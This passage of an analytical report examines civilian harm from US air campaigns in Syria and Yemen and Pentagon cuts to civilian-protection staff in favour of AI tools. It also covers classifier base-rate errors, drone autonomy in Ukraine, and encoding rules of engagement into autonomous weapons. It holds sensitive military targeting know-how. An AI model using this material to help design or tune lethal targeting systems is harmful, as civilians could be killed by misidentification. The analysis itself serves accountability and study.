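RAND, a research organization that the Pentagon often employs, studied the battle for Raqqa, the Syrian city that the coalition and Kurdish-led forces took from Islamic State between June and October 2017. Baldor of the Associated Press reports that, by some estimates, the coalition's bombardment killed more than 1,600 civilians. According to Military Times (2022), RAND found that American forces had followed their own policies, which went beyond what the law of war requires, but that these policies still did not do enough to prevent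 avoidable harm. RAND did not accuse the coalition of breaking the law. It named the conditions on the ground and a lack of good intelligence as the major causes of civilian casualties.

The coalition lacked intelligence partly because it had decided to keep its own soldiers out of danger. The United States capped its presence in Syria at 500 troops, although commanders could exceed the cap and about 2,000 were there by the end. It relied on local allies for the ground fighting. *Military's Bloody Battle for Raqqa Seen as ‘Cautionary Tale’* (2022) reports that the United States flew about 95% of the air strikes and fired all the artillery. With so few American troops near the front, the officers directing the strikes often could not tell fighters from residents.

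CBS News reports that, according to RAND, the coalition gave allied Syrian fighters a one-hour session on the law of war and no other systematic training. When those fighters came under attack, American forces carried out "self-defense" strikes with little time to check for civilians. Most strikes in the battle were dynamic, meaning they weren't planned in advance, according to a RAND article republished by the Syrian activist group Raqqa is Being Slaughtered Silently.

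The military also judged the results of its own strikes. RAND's *Trying to Forestall the Next Civilian Casualty Horror* (2022) warns that this invites confirmation bias, because officers who thought a strike carried little risk have no reason to look for bodies afterwards. It also says the military tended to dismiss reports from outside groups, whose evidence could have shown where its estimates were wrong. Michael McNerney, who led the Raqqa study, said the Pentagon had "exactly zero permanent staff" whose sole priority was to prepare the military to reduce civilian harm.

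Many civilians died in Raqqa even though American forces there mostly seem to have followed the rules, which Talon Anvil reportedly did not. Rules that require care in each strike can do little to protect civilians when commanders have chosen a way of fighting that leaves them unable to see who is in the buildings.

### Yemen in 2024 and 2025

The United States has fought two air campaigns against the Houthis, the armed group that controls much of Yemen and was attacking ships in the Red Sea. Under President Biden, American and British forces bombed the Houthis from January 2024 to January 2025. Under President Trump, American forces bombed them from 15 March to early May 2025. The two campaigns allow a closer comparison than most because they had the same enemy and were less than two months apart.

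Neither administration published its rules of engagement for the campaign against the Houthis. The nearest known change came in February 2025, when Hegseth signed a directive on strikes and raids outside conventional battlefields. CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* reported that it loosened executive oversight and widened the range of people commanders could target. An official told Air Force Times (2025) that it was partly a response to the Biden administration's heavy involvement in approving strikes, which military leaders blamed for slow action against time-sensitive targets. On an Air Force website, the 315th Airlift Wing quotes Hegseth describing the new approach as "pushing authority down". It is unclear how far the directive affected the campaign.

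The death tolls differ greatly between the campaigns, regardless of who counted them. The Yemen Data Project collects reports from open sources. The Costs of War Project at Brown University published figures that the Yemeni human rights group Mwatana gathered by investigating 46 strike incidents. The Pentagon reported its figure for 2025 to Congress in August 2026, and Responsible Statecraft's *Pentagon says it killed at least 150 Yemeni civilians last year* (2026) summarizes that report.

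| Source | Civilians killed, 2024 campaign | Civilians killed, 2025 campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Yemen Data Project | 21 | At least 238 |
| Costs of War Project | 5 | 208 |
| Pentagon | None acknowledged | 153 |

Airwars' count for the 2025 campaign is similar, at 224 or more civilian deaths. Its study *The U.S. killed almost as many civilians in 52 days* compares that total with the toll from the previous 23 years of American action in Yemen. Airwars counted at least 258 civilian deaths in that earlier period, according to Middle East Eye's *'Unprecedented' civilian death toll in Yemen from US air strikes in 2025* (2025).

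The rise comes mainly from more civilian deaths per strike, not from more strikes. The Yemen Data Project counted 339 American strikes in the 53 days of the 2025 campaign, more than in the whole earlier campaign, and they killed about seven civilians for every ten strikes. The earlier campaign killed about one civilian for every 16 strikes if it had nearly as many strikes, or one for every eight if it had only half as many. Civilian deaths per strike therefore rose between five and eleven times. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) gives a much higher figure of 930 strikes from 2023 to January 2025, which would make the increase larger still, although it may count strikes differently.

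Two attacks account for most of the 2025 deaths. On 17 April, American aircraft hit the fuel port of Ras Isa and killed 84 civilians, by the Yemen Data Project's count. On 28 April, according to Airwars' *U.S. Forces in Yemen*, a strike on a detention centre in Saada killed 68 people, most of them probably African migrants. Without them, the total falls to about 86. Much of the earlier toll also came from one attack, a 2024 strike on a coast guard building in the port of Salif, for which Airwars' *Civilian Casualties* records 14 reported deaths.

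Both Ras Isa and the Saada centre were fixed sites that staff had time to study, so the official argument for looser approval, the need to act before a target disappears, does not explain either attack. A Saudi-led strike had killed dozens of detainees in the same Saada compound in 2022. Somebody either accepted the danger to civilians or failed to find out who was there.

The targets also changed. According to Yemen Monitor, Airwars found that civilian harm in 2025 was concentrated in Sanaa and Saada, while harm under Biden had occurred in less populated western areas. In leaked messages from the first day of the 2025 campaign, Trump's national security adviser wrote that the Houthis' top missile officer had walked into his girlfriend's building, which had since collapsed. Even under the same rules of engagement, a force that bombs apartment buildings in a capital will usually kill more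 bystanders than one that bombs radars on the coast. But pursuing commanders into apartment buildings requires a decision to permit such strikes, so the change of targets is partly a result of looser limits and not a separate explanation for the harm.

The pace of the strikes made careful checks harder. Wes Bryant, who had led the Pentagon's branch for assessing civilian harm, told Airwars that it was a "near impossibility" to match the precautions of other campaigns at that pace. He pointed to the dense cities, the lack of partner forces on the ground and the limited intelligence.

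The strikes also became harder for outsiders to check. AP's *New US airstrike campaign targeting Yemen’s Houthi rebels more intense than last* found that Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, gave details of most strikes under Biden but stopped doing so in 2025. As a result, the only public description of a target often came from the Houthis. The Yemen Data Project warns that independent reporting from Houthi-held areas is shrinking, which could distort its count. But the large rise is unlikely to have been mere propaganda, because the Pentagon itself counted 153 deaths from just three strikes and was still assessing 15 other incidents.

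### Do tight rules endanger troops?

Soldiers in Afghanistan complained that McChrystal's directive put them in danger, and the refusal to fire a missile to support the wounded Ranger's platoon shows how it could. A British sergeant in Helmand province, where fighting was heavy, said "our hands are tied". Critics whose views are described in War on the Rocks raise the same objection about wars between large armies. They argue that rules stricter than the law make soldiers hesitate and lead to deaths, and that the United States could not win such a war while following them.

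The best available evidence on the objection that tight rules endanger troops is soldiers' death rate in ground fighting, where they most need air strikes and artillery. If the objection is right, tight rules should have raised that rate. War on the Rocks reports that the rate, adjusted for the amount of fighting, was 7% lower in 2012 than in 2006, the year before ISAF's first tactical directive.

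This makes large and lasting harm to troops unlikely but does not rule out a smaller effect. Evacuation of the wounded became much faster after 2009, which would lower the death rate even if some soldiers were being shot because of the rules. Comparing only 2006 with 2012 could also miss a rise in 2009 and 2010, when restraint was strictest and Petraeus thought his predecessor's policies had gone too far.

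Restraint can also bring soldiers some protection later. In January 2010 a crowd in Afghanistan's Garmsir district, angered by a false rumour that Americans had defaced a Koran, threw bricks at a Marine battalion and gave several Marines concussions. The Marines used less force than their rules allowed. Over the following months the battalion was among the best in the country at finding roadside bombs, largely because residents gave it tips. This is weak evidence because it comes from one battalion, but its commanders thought their good relations with the Afghans were their best protection.

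The objection is much weaker for an air campaign like the one in Yemen, where no American infantry depended on strikes for protection. Stricter approval rules there might still have let a missile crew escape and fire at a ship. That risk would have been small when the target was a fuel port, because it could not move.

### The Pentagon's civilian-harm offices

After criticism of its record in Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan, the Pentagon adopted a plan in August 2022 to build the permanent staff it had lacked. Under the resulting programme, Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response, specialists in the regional commands studied where civilians lived and moved so that commanders could consider this before approving a strike. The programme also included a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence and work on a database of incidents.

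In 2025, Hegseth cut the number of people working on civilian harm from about 200 to fewer than 40, according to the Czech site Natoaktual, which summarized a report by Politico. Turse (2026) reported in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon had also scrapped the database. The center went from 40 people to nine, and Central Command's team from ten to one, according to Truthout's *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*. The remaining staff at the center may not investigate major incidents such as the Minab school strike. When Airwars tried to send evidence of casualties to Southern Command, which covers Latin America, it learned that the command had no way to handle the evidence.

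Senior commanders had advised against the cuts. Early in 2025, Hegseth asked them to choose between a 65% reduction in staff, a small office in Washington, and abolition. ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (2026) reports that nine chose the first option, which preserved the most, and the other two asked to keep everything. Central Command, which then had 16 civilian protection posts by ProPublica's count, warned in a memo of "an increased risk of target misidentification". Its officers were defending the programme as a way to hit the right targets, so their objection is hard to attribute to reluctance to use force.

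The Pentagon and its officials have given several reasons for the cuts. Current and former officials told ProPublica that Hegseth considered the focus on civilians "woke" and at odds with "maximum lethality", and he later promised generals an end to "politically correct and overbearing rules of engagement". Officially, the Pentagon says it is reviewing how the offices are organized and will move their work directly into the combatant commands, Natoaktual reports. But the programme already had people inside the commands, and the cuts removed nearly all of them at Central Command, which was fighting the largest campaigns. Moving the offices' work into the commands could still be a sensible reform, since advisers who sit with the planners may have more influence than an office in Washington.

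Another explanation is that software can do the programme's work. Truthout reports that troops now use AI tools, including the Maven system, to assess the civilian surroundings of a target. A defence official called Maven a "better layer of protection", according to The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War*. Maven might well help with map checks, but it would be less useful for the work RAND found missing after Raqqa, such as taking a bereaved family's report seriously and telling the officers who approved the strike that they were wrong. By August 2026, after American strikes had killed hundreds of civilians in Yemen and Iran, the Pentagon was considering a partial revival of the programme.

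## How often machine selection picks the wrong target

Software such as Maven can replace the people who used to check targets only if, among other things, it is wrong rarely enough. Developers often report accuracy, the share of all cases that a system gets right, but a commander needs to know what share of the selected people or objects are not valid targets. That share can be high even when accuracy is close to 100%.

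### Why an accurate classifier can select many civilians

A classifier is software that sorts people or objects into classes, such as fighters and civilians. Its sensitivity is the share of fighters it selects, and its specificity is the share of civilians it leaves out. Let p be the share of fighters in the population it scans. The share of the selected people who are civilians is then

(1 − p)(1 − specificity) / [p × sensitivity + (1 − p)(1 − specificity)]

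The numerator counts the civilians the software selects, and the denominator counts everybody it selects.

Suppose an army uses software to scan the records of 100,000 adults in a city, 2% of whom are fighters. The software has a sensitivity of 90%, so it selects 1,800 of the 2,000 fighters. Its specificity is 99%, so it also selects 1% of the 98,000 civilians, which is 980 people. About 35% of the 2,780 people on the list are therefore civilians. The software still classifies 98.8% of the adults correctly, compared with 98% for a program that selects nobody.

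The next table keeps the same software and changes only the number of fighters in the city.

| Fighters among 100,000 adults | Fighters selected | Civilians selected | Civilians' share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 45,000 | 500 | 1% |
| 20,000 | 18,000 | 800 | 4% |
| 2,000 | 1,800 | 980 | 35% |
| 200 | 180 | 998 | 85% |

A developer who tested the software on equal numbers of fighters and civilians could accurately report that about 1% of its selections were wrong. If an army then used it in the city with 2,000 fighters, the share of wrong selections would be more than thirty times higher. For the same reason, Lavender's reported error rate would not apply in a place with fewer militants.

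The share of civilians on the list can also change during a campaign. If half of the 2,000 fighters leave the city, the software will select 900 fighters and about 980 civilians. More than half the people on the list will then be civilians, although the shorter list might look like progress.

A commander can make the list more accurate by scanning only people whom other evidence already connects to a military site, such as an ammunition store. Fighters will make up more of that group than of the whole city. But the gain may be smaller than the formula suggests. Civilians who visit the store for innocent reasons probably resemble fighters in the data more than other civilians do, so the software might wrongly select 5% of them instead of 1%.

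Suppose officers lower the score needed to get on the list, so that sensitivity rises to 95% and specificity falls to 97%. In the city with 2,000 fighters, the list gains 100 fighters and 1,960 civilians, and 61% of the people on it are now civilians. To cut that share to 5% with the original sensitivity, they would need a specificity of about 99.9%.

Searches for one person have the same problem in a more extreme form. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) discuss Clearview AI, which has offered Ukraine its facial recognition service and claims to hold 2 billion images from Russian social media. They consider the system's reliability unclear. If it wrongly matched only one image in a million, a search for one face would still produce about 2,000 false matches. An operator would presumably see only the closest matches, but if the collection has no picture of the wanted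 person, all of those would show other people.

### Vehicles, radars and people

A machine's mistakes about radars and vehicles are easier to measure than its mistakes about people. Testers can park a tank in a field, fly a sensor over it and know the right answer, which won't change during the day. Radars are easier still because their emissions identify them. Some vehicles are harder because an army and a farmer may drive the same model of pickup.

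The right answer for a person depends on what they are doing, because civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. This means p can change from one hour to the next, even if nobody enters or leaves the city. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) also points out that most people whom an attacker must spare wear no emblem marking them as protected.

Developers can avoid this difficulty by choosing a feature that is easier to detect. *HMD Vision-based Teleoperating UGV and UAV for Hostile Environment using Deep Learning* (2016) describes an experimental system for remote-controlled robots that labels anybody holding a gun a "probable terrorist" and anybody without one a civilian. It also displays a percentage probability that the person is a terrorist. Even if the system detected every gun, it would label a shopkeeper guarding his shop with a rifle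 a probable terrorist and an empty-handed bomb-maker a civilian. A test of how well it detects guns would not count either label as an error.

Testers also need a list of known fighters and civilians to compare with the software's output. For an insurgency, that list usually comes from intelligence officers, who may be wrong. If they have listed the town's traffic police as fighters, software that selects traffic police will score higher than software that leaves them out. The test measures how closely the software agrees with the officers, which is useful to know but is not the software's error rate.

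### Published tests in unfamiliar conditions

Little is public about how well military systems recognize targets. Wood and colleagues note that armed forces classify many details of new systems or publish only some of them, so outsiders must make educated guesses. No armed force appears to have published how often an AI weapon chose the wrong target in combat. Most of the open evidence comes from researchers who test similar software on public image collections.

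*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (November 2026) tested neural networks that identify vehicle types in images from synthetic aperture radar, which works at night and through cloud. One network identified the vehicle correctly 96.8% of the time on scenes that had appeared in its training images, but only 22.8% of the time on new scenes.

Part of the reason is that the network had learned which patch of ground went with which vehicle. The researchers erased the central square of each image in MSTAR, a well-known collection, which removed the vehicle and left only a strip of ground 16 pixels wide around the edge. The network still named the missing vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, about seven times the rate expected by chance. In ATRNet-STAR, a newer collection, it was correct 63.3% of the time, or 25 times the chance rate. A much smaller network that the researchers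 trained from scratch on MSTAR showed the same effect.

This shortcut fails when the vehicle appears in a new scene. A network that used only the background scored 75.6% on the training scenes and 6.9% on new ones. When the researchers removed the background and kept the vehicle, accuracy on new scenes rose from 22.8% to 30.8%, close to the best published result for images of this kind. That recovers only 8 of the 74 percentage points lost when the scene changed, so misleading backgrounds explain a small part of the drop.

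The 22.8% measures how often the network named the exact type of vehicle, so it does not imply that a weapon with this software would hit civilians in 77% of its strikes. An attacker who mistakes one enemy tank for another has harmed no civilian. An army may also have more varied images than the public collections provide. The accuracy figures do not show whether the network was less confident about the new scenes. If it was, a weapon could hold fire whenever the network's confidence fell below a set level.

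The test is more useful as a warning about how armies check their systems. An army is likely to have many images of captured enemy vehicles on its own training grounds and few from the towns where it will fight. If it trains and tests software on the training-ground images, it could measure 97% accuracy and see no sign of a problem. It would need to test the software in places missing from the training data, preferably ones that resemble the battlefield.

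Other tests do not measure how often software mistakes civilians for military targets, the error that matters most to civilians. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (August 2026) tested ready-made detection software on new military images, some with small or partly hidden objects. To include software trained on civilian pictures, the researchers used only two classes, "person" and "vehicle", which put cars and buses in the same class as tanks and military trucks. This is a sensible way to test whether software can find an object, but a detector could get a perfect score without being able to tell a tank from a bus or a soldier from a nurse.

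Newer general-purpose models can still misidentify targets. In *Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (2026), three language models that can process images each misjudged at least once whether a drone in a picture was civilian or hostile.

### When every weapon makes the same mistake

An average error rate does not show the risk that weapons with the same software will all fail together. Suppose an air force carries out 1,000 strikes with weapons that pick the wrong target 5% of the time. On average, 50 strikes will be wrong. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation is the square root of 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95, or about 7, so the number of wrong strikes will nearly always be between 30 and 70.

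Now suppose that all the weapons fail in the same conditions, and that each campaign has a 5% chance of meeting those conditions. The average is still 50, but in 95% of campaigns no strike hits the wrong target, and in the other 5% all 1,000 do.

Real weapons would fall somewhere between these extremes. Let N be the number of strikes, e the error rate and r the correlation between the errors of any two strikes. The variance in the number of wrong strikes is

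N × e(1 − e) × [1 + (N − 1)r]

A fairly weak correlation between errors (r = 0.1) raises the standard deviation from 7 to about 69. A campaign with 150 wrong strikes would then be unremarkable, but it would be almost impossible if errors were independent.

Shared faults also make a clean test record less reassuring. If errors are independent and the true rate is 5%, the chance of 60 trials without an error is less than 5%, so 60 clean trials are fairly good evidence that the rate is lower. But if the weapons fail only when snow covers the ground and the army tests them in July, the fault won't show up in 60 trials or in 600.

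A commander can guard against shared faults by launching a few weapons first and checking what they hit. In the extreme case where all strikes succeed or all fail, an air force could launch ten weapons and send the other 990 only if the results were good. This would reduce the expected number of wrong strikes from 50 to one half. It would do almost nothing about independent errors, which are as likely in the last strike as in the first. Someone would also have to find out what the first ten weapons hit, which could be hard when a weapon has no radio link and destroys its camera on impact.

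### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

Most of the AI that guides attack drones in Ukraine provides only terminal guidance, steering the drone over the last part of the flight after a pilot has chosen the target. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test of one such drone, the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, which dozens of Ukrainian units use. The drone carried no explosive. The pilot flew it by hand and picked out a car that an employee was driving along a dirt road. When a red flash on his screen showed that the drone had locked on, he let go of the control stick and the drone flew itself to the car. Its onboard computer can take control for the last 500 metres.

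The Bumblebee, another drone in Ukrainian service, has shown why armies want drones that can finish an attack after losing contact with their crews. VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* recounts an attack on a warehouse near the Russian-held village of Borysivka, where a reconnaissance drone had found signs of a Russian drone crew. Russian jamming brought down two ordinary drones. The Bumblebee's crew then compared the drone's camera picture with a digital map, confirmed they had the right building and locked on. The drone lost all contact with them near the ground but still hit the wall. Nobody knows whether it hurt any soldiers. According to the manufacturer's documents, the Bumblebee had made more than 1,000 combat flights by the spring of 2025.

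Base-rate arithmetic does not apply to these attacks, because the software does not search a population for matches. If the warehouse had been full of families, the crew would have made the mistake. NPR reports that the Lupynis's network recognizes vehicles, light armoured vehicles, tanks and flying objects. The old car in the test was a vehicle, but only a person could know whether it was a military one.

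Terminal guidance can still go wrong in two ways. The software might lose the right lorry and follow a similar one beside it. And once the link is lost, nobody can call off the attack. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes 18 seconds to cover 500 metres, which is long enough for a bus to pull up beside the target.

Letting the drone pick the target as well is at an early stage. In Nover's interview *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, said that "killer robots" were not yet in use on the Ukrainian battlefield. However, *Ukraine's one-time test used fully autonomous drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) reports that Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told New Scientist in June 2026 that fully autonomous drones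 had killed Russian soldiers in a single battlefield test two years earlier. The claim comes from a company that sells drones, and nobody appears to have confirmed it.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian Molniya drone crashed into a wall near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine, and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. Kramer (2026) investigated the attack for the New York Times in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. Bondar told him that it would be the first documented case in which a Russian drone with self-targeting AI had killed civilians.

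According to the Ukrainian officers and experts Kramer interviewed, people chose the petrol station and programmed the drone to fly to it. People had also trained its software to recognize certain kinds of object and loaded pictures of the terrain for navigation. They launched it into a city with no way to call it back. Once the drone was close to the station, the software selected the exact object to hit, most likely a propane tank.

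The drone hit the wall before it reached a tank. The three deaths therefore seem to have resulted from a navigation failure, and they are not evidence of how often such software picks the wrong object. If everything had worked, the drone would have blown up a propane tank at a petrol station, possibly with more people nearby. Local air defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming its experimental drones at civilian objects such as fuel pumps and propane tanks, and at military recruitment centres. It is unclear why Russia chose these targets. Better recognition would not have made the attack lawful, because the people who sent the drone had already chosen a civilian petrol station.

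The finding that software chose the final target depends mostly on Ukrainian evidence. Meduza's *NYT: A fully autonomous Russian AI drone* (2026) lists the reasons for this finding. The drone was one of about six flying together, none of which was sending radio signals. Drones of this type from Zaporizhzhia had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and contained Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars. The Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita points out in *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* that a missing antenna does not prove that a drone chose its own target, because the drone could have been following a preset route.

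The stronger evidence is the computer code. The module from the Zaporizhzhia strike was unencrypted, so Ukrainian specialists could examine it, and they said the code showed which objects the drone had been trained to attack. No independent expert seems to have checked this. The Times photographed Nvidia modules in two other drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed what the modules were. Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. Outlook India (2026) adds that Russia has not publicly confirmed using autonomous targeting. The account is plausible and fairly detailed, but it would be better supported if someone outside Ukraine had examined the code.

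Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, told Kramer that the drone was a tool "trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". If so, its developers took the same risk as an army that tests its software only on familiar training grounds, since a real street may differ from a simulated one in ways nobody anticipated. There is no evidence that such a difference caused the crash.

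Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, has said that Ukrainian forces are testing AI systems that select targets independently during attacks in Russian-annexed Crimea. Meduza wrote in August 2026 that it knew of no reported deaths from those attacks.

### Human pilots who could see their victims

Human drone pilots have deliberately killed far more civilians in Ukraine than autonomous drones are known to have. In *They are hunting us* (2025), the UN Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine investigated attacks in Kherson province that began in July 2024. Russian pilots across the Dnipro River flew small drones, mostly commercial models adapted to drop explosives, and watched their targets through the cameras. By May 2025 the attacks had killed almost 150 civilians and injured hundreds.

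The pilots chased people who were walking, cycling or waiting for a bus, and attacked ambulances. In January 2025 a 47-year-old woman was out with her dog when two drones approached. She tried to hide under a bush, and the drones dropped explosives on either side of her. The Commission found no soldiers or military equipment at the scene of the incidents it investigated. Most attacks took place in daylight.

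The Commission examined more than 300 videos from the drones' own cameras and worked out where 124 of them had been filmed. It concluded that the pilots could clearly see that their victims were civilians, so these were not cases of mistaken identity. It also found that the attacks followed an organizational policy and amounted to the crime against humanity of murder. Russia did not answer the Commission's questions. It has accused Ukraine of similar attacks, which the Commission could not verify because Russia did not cooperate.

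Later investigations found the same practice over a larger area. The Commission's *UN Commission says Russian drones target civilians and destroy infrastructure* (September 2025) described attacks along more than 300 kilometres of the river. By November, according to Euromaidan Press (2025), the Commission had interviewed 226 people, located 247 incidents, and concluded that Russian forces were also guilty of forcibly transferring the population.

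Civilian deaths from short-range drones have continued to rise. Reuters' *UN reports jump in Ukraine civilian toll driven by drone attacks* (2026) cites UN figures of 418 killed in the first half of 2026, up from 218 in the same period of 2025. In October 2026, these drones killed 68 civilians and injured 380, according to the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026). Some of these people were probably bystanders or victims of honest mistakes, and both governments deny targeting civilians. The figures do not separate drones that a pilot steered all the way from those with terminal guidance.

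Pilots fly vast numbers of short-range drones, while Russia and Ukraine have only begun to test drones that choose their own targets, so these totals don't show that autonomous drones are safer. Nobody has published the number of autonomous attacks, so nobody outside the two armies can compare deaths per attack. The Kherson attacks do show that having a person watch the target and make the final choice is not enough to protect civilians.

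An order to attack anything that moves is much easier to automate than an order to spare civilians. Telegram channels linked to the Russian units published maps of a "red zone" in Kherson and warned that any movement inside it was a target. Conflict researchers would call this indiscriminate violence, even though the pilots aimed at each victim individually. Software could carry out the same order without telling fighters from civilians. It would only have to find people and vehicles, the two classes that researchers used in the August 2026 test of ready-made detectors.

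## Whether rules of engagement can be enforced inside the machine

A sensor can detect movement, so software can carry out an order to attack anything that moves. Most rules of engagement also contain words such as "hostile" and "excessive", and engineers have to find something the machine can measure in place of these words.

*Maintaining Command and Control (C2) of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020), by Cherry and Johnson, two law professors at the US Naval War College, compares an autonomous weapon with a platoon of Marines. The platoon has some freedom in how it carries out its mission, but it must stay within the commander's intent, the law and the rules of engagement. A weapon likewise works within limits that people set in advance. Cherry and Johnson conclude that existing law and responsible state policy give commanders enough control. Their comparison leaves out the step of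 converting rules that Marines receive in words into the numbers a weapon needs.

### One order turned into numbers

Suppose a commander sends an armed drone carrying small missiles over a valley with this order:

> Until noon, attack enemy rocket launchers in the valley, but stay away from the two villages. Make no more than three attacks. Do not attack if you expect more than two civilian deaths, or if the crew is surrendering. If you lose contact, come home.

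Engineers might translate it as follows.

| Part of the order | Machine limit | What testers can measure |
|---|---|---|
| In the valley, away from the villages | A boundary in map coordinates, with a 500-metre gap around each village | Shots that land outside the boundary |
| Until noon | No missile may land after 12:00 | Late impacts |
| Enemy rocket launchers | A score of at least 0.95 against a target profile | How often other objects score 0.95 |
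| No more than three attacks | A counter | Whether a fourth attack ever happens |
| No more than two expected civilian deaths | An estimate of two or less | Shots above the limit, and how far estimates differ from real deaths |
| Come home if contact fails | No new attacks after 60 seconds without a signal, then a set route home | What the drone does when testers cut the link |
| Not if the crew is surrendering | No direct equivalent | Only how well software detects chosen signs, such as raised hands |

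The area limit is easy to test, but it needs a margin for navigation errors. Suppose these errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20 metres, and engineers draw the machine's boundary 60 metres inside the commander's. A shot aimed exactly at the machine's boundary then has about a 1 in 740 chance of landing outside the commander's boundary. If jamming of satellite navigation raises the standard deviation to 200 metres, the chance becomes 38%. The software therefore also needs a rule to hold fire when its position estimate becomes too uncertain.

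A counter works well on one drone but not on several that cannot communicate. If the commander allows three attacks in the valley and sends ten drones, each with its own limit of three, they could make 30. To keep the total at three, the commander has to divide the attacks among the drones before launch. Three drones might get one each, and the other seven could not attack a launcher even if they found one.

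The effect of the casualty limit depends on the software's built-in assumptions about people the drone cannot detect. Suppose the limit is two expected deaths, and the drone detects three people in the open near a launcher, each with a 50% chance of dying in the strike. That gives 1.5 expected deaths. Planners have also assumed a 20% chance that four people are inside a nearby shed, each with the same chance of dying, which adds 0.4. The total is 1.9, so the drone may fire. If the true chance that the shed is occupied is 80%, the expected toll is 3.1 and the drone should have held fire. It would still pass a test of whether it ever fires when its own estimate is above two. Finding out whether the limit protects anybody requires comparing the estimates with the actual deaths, which Israeli forces rarely did in Gaza.

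### Judgements that no sensor can measure

The limit of two, like any casualty threshold, does not determine whether the harm would be excessive, and the drone may be unable to detect whether a launcher is about to fire or has run out of rockets. Engineers could give each type of target a value and adjust the casualty limit to match. The commander would then have judged proportionality before anyone had seen the launcher, a difficulty that Sari and the ICRC disagree about.

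Hostile intent is harder still, because sensors can detect what people do but not why. Engineers might replace the rule about intent with a rule about speed, so that software at a checkpoint treats a car as hostile if it keeps coming at more than 60 kilometres an hour after a warning. Testers can check how accurately the software measures speed, but they can't learn from firing-range trials how many speeding drivers are attackers and how many are taking someone to hospital.

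Surrender raises a similar problem, since a crew that climbs out and walks away from its launcher may be giving up, running away or fetching more rockets. If the commander accepts a stricter limit than the order requires, the drone could hold fire whenever anyone is standing in the open near the launcher, and the software would not have to tell these cases apart. This would protect nearly every crew that tried to surrender, but it would also spare many crews that had only stepped out for a break.

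Such a limit is useful wherever an army can accept sometimes holding fire on a valid target. The army will miss some targets, and more once the enemy notices and leaves a man, or a dummy, beside every launcher. The limit is much less useful for judging hostile intent at a barracks gate, where waiting for certainty may get soldiers killed.

### Arkin's ethical governor

In 2009 Ronald Arkin, the roboticist who argued that robots could obey the law of war better than soldiers, published with two colleagues a design for enforcing rules like these. They called it an ethical governor, after the device that stops a steam engine from running too fast. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon that would carry it out.

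Suppose the drone proposes to fire at a launcher parked beside a barn. The governor checks the proposal against a list of prohibitions from the law of war and the rules of engagement, such as bans on attacking hospitals or firing outside the permitted area. If any of them applies, the drone is not allowed to fire, however valuable the launcher is.

If no prohibition applies, the governor checks for an order that requires the attack. Without one, the drone must hold fire. A fuel lorry on the same road might be a lawful target, but the governor would block an attack on it because the commander ordered attacks only on launchers.

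The governor then estimates the harm from each available weapon and way of using it, searching for an option that would probably destroy the launcher without exceeding the harm allowed for a target of that importance. A large missile might bring down the barn and kill a family inside, while a smaller one fired from the other side might not. If an option stays within the limit, the governor permits the drone to fire. Otherwise it blocks the attack.

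Let P be the number of prohibitions that apply, O the number of orders that require the attack, h the estimated harm from the chosen option and H the permitted harm. The governor allows fire only if

P = 0 and O ≥ 1 and h ≤ H

A proposal has to pass every check, so the importance of a target cannot outweigh a prohibition. This is safer than training a weapon on a single score that adds launchers destroyed and subtracts civilians killed, because destroying enough launchers would offset any number of civilian deaths.

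Arkin's team tested the governor in a computer simulation. One scenario drew on an incident in Afghanistan in 2006, when an American drone filmed Taliban fighters lined up at a funeral and American forces held fire. In the simulation, the governor also blocked the attack, because the list of protected places included cemeteries.

The governor depends entirely on the information it receives. If the sensors misidentify a wedding party as fighters, a proposed attack can pass all three checks and kill the guests. Somebody must also choose H before harm can be estimated, so the governor enforces that person's judgement about acceptable deaths. No armed force is known to have fielded the design.

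### What came after the governor

*Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), a January call for proposals from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began an effort to measure how well autonomous weapons can follow human ethical norms. According to DARPA, the programme aims to produce numerical measures of how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready a system is to act in it. It does not build weapons or design the algorithms that control them.

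Seven contractors, including Lockheed Martin and the University of New South Wales, are developing software that generates many versions of a scenario, from ethically easy to ethically hard. One, CoVar, received $8 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Military takes on question of when AI is the right thing*. The programme manager, T. J. Klausutis, said that "we don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible".

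A reliable scale of difficulty would be useful even if no machine did well on it. A commander could forbid a weapon from operating in any situation rated above three out of ten. But somebody has to decide the right answer in each test scenario, and experts may disagree most about the hard ones. Keller, in *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*, describes ASIMOV as a 24-month programme, so contracts that began in late 2024 should end around the end of 2026. DARPA does not appear to have published any results.

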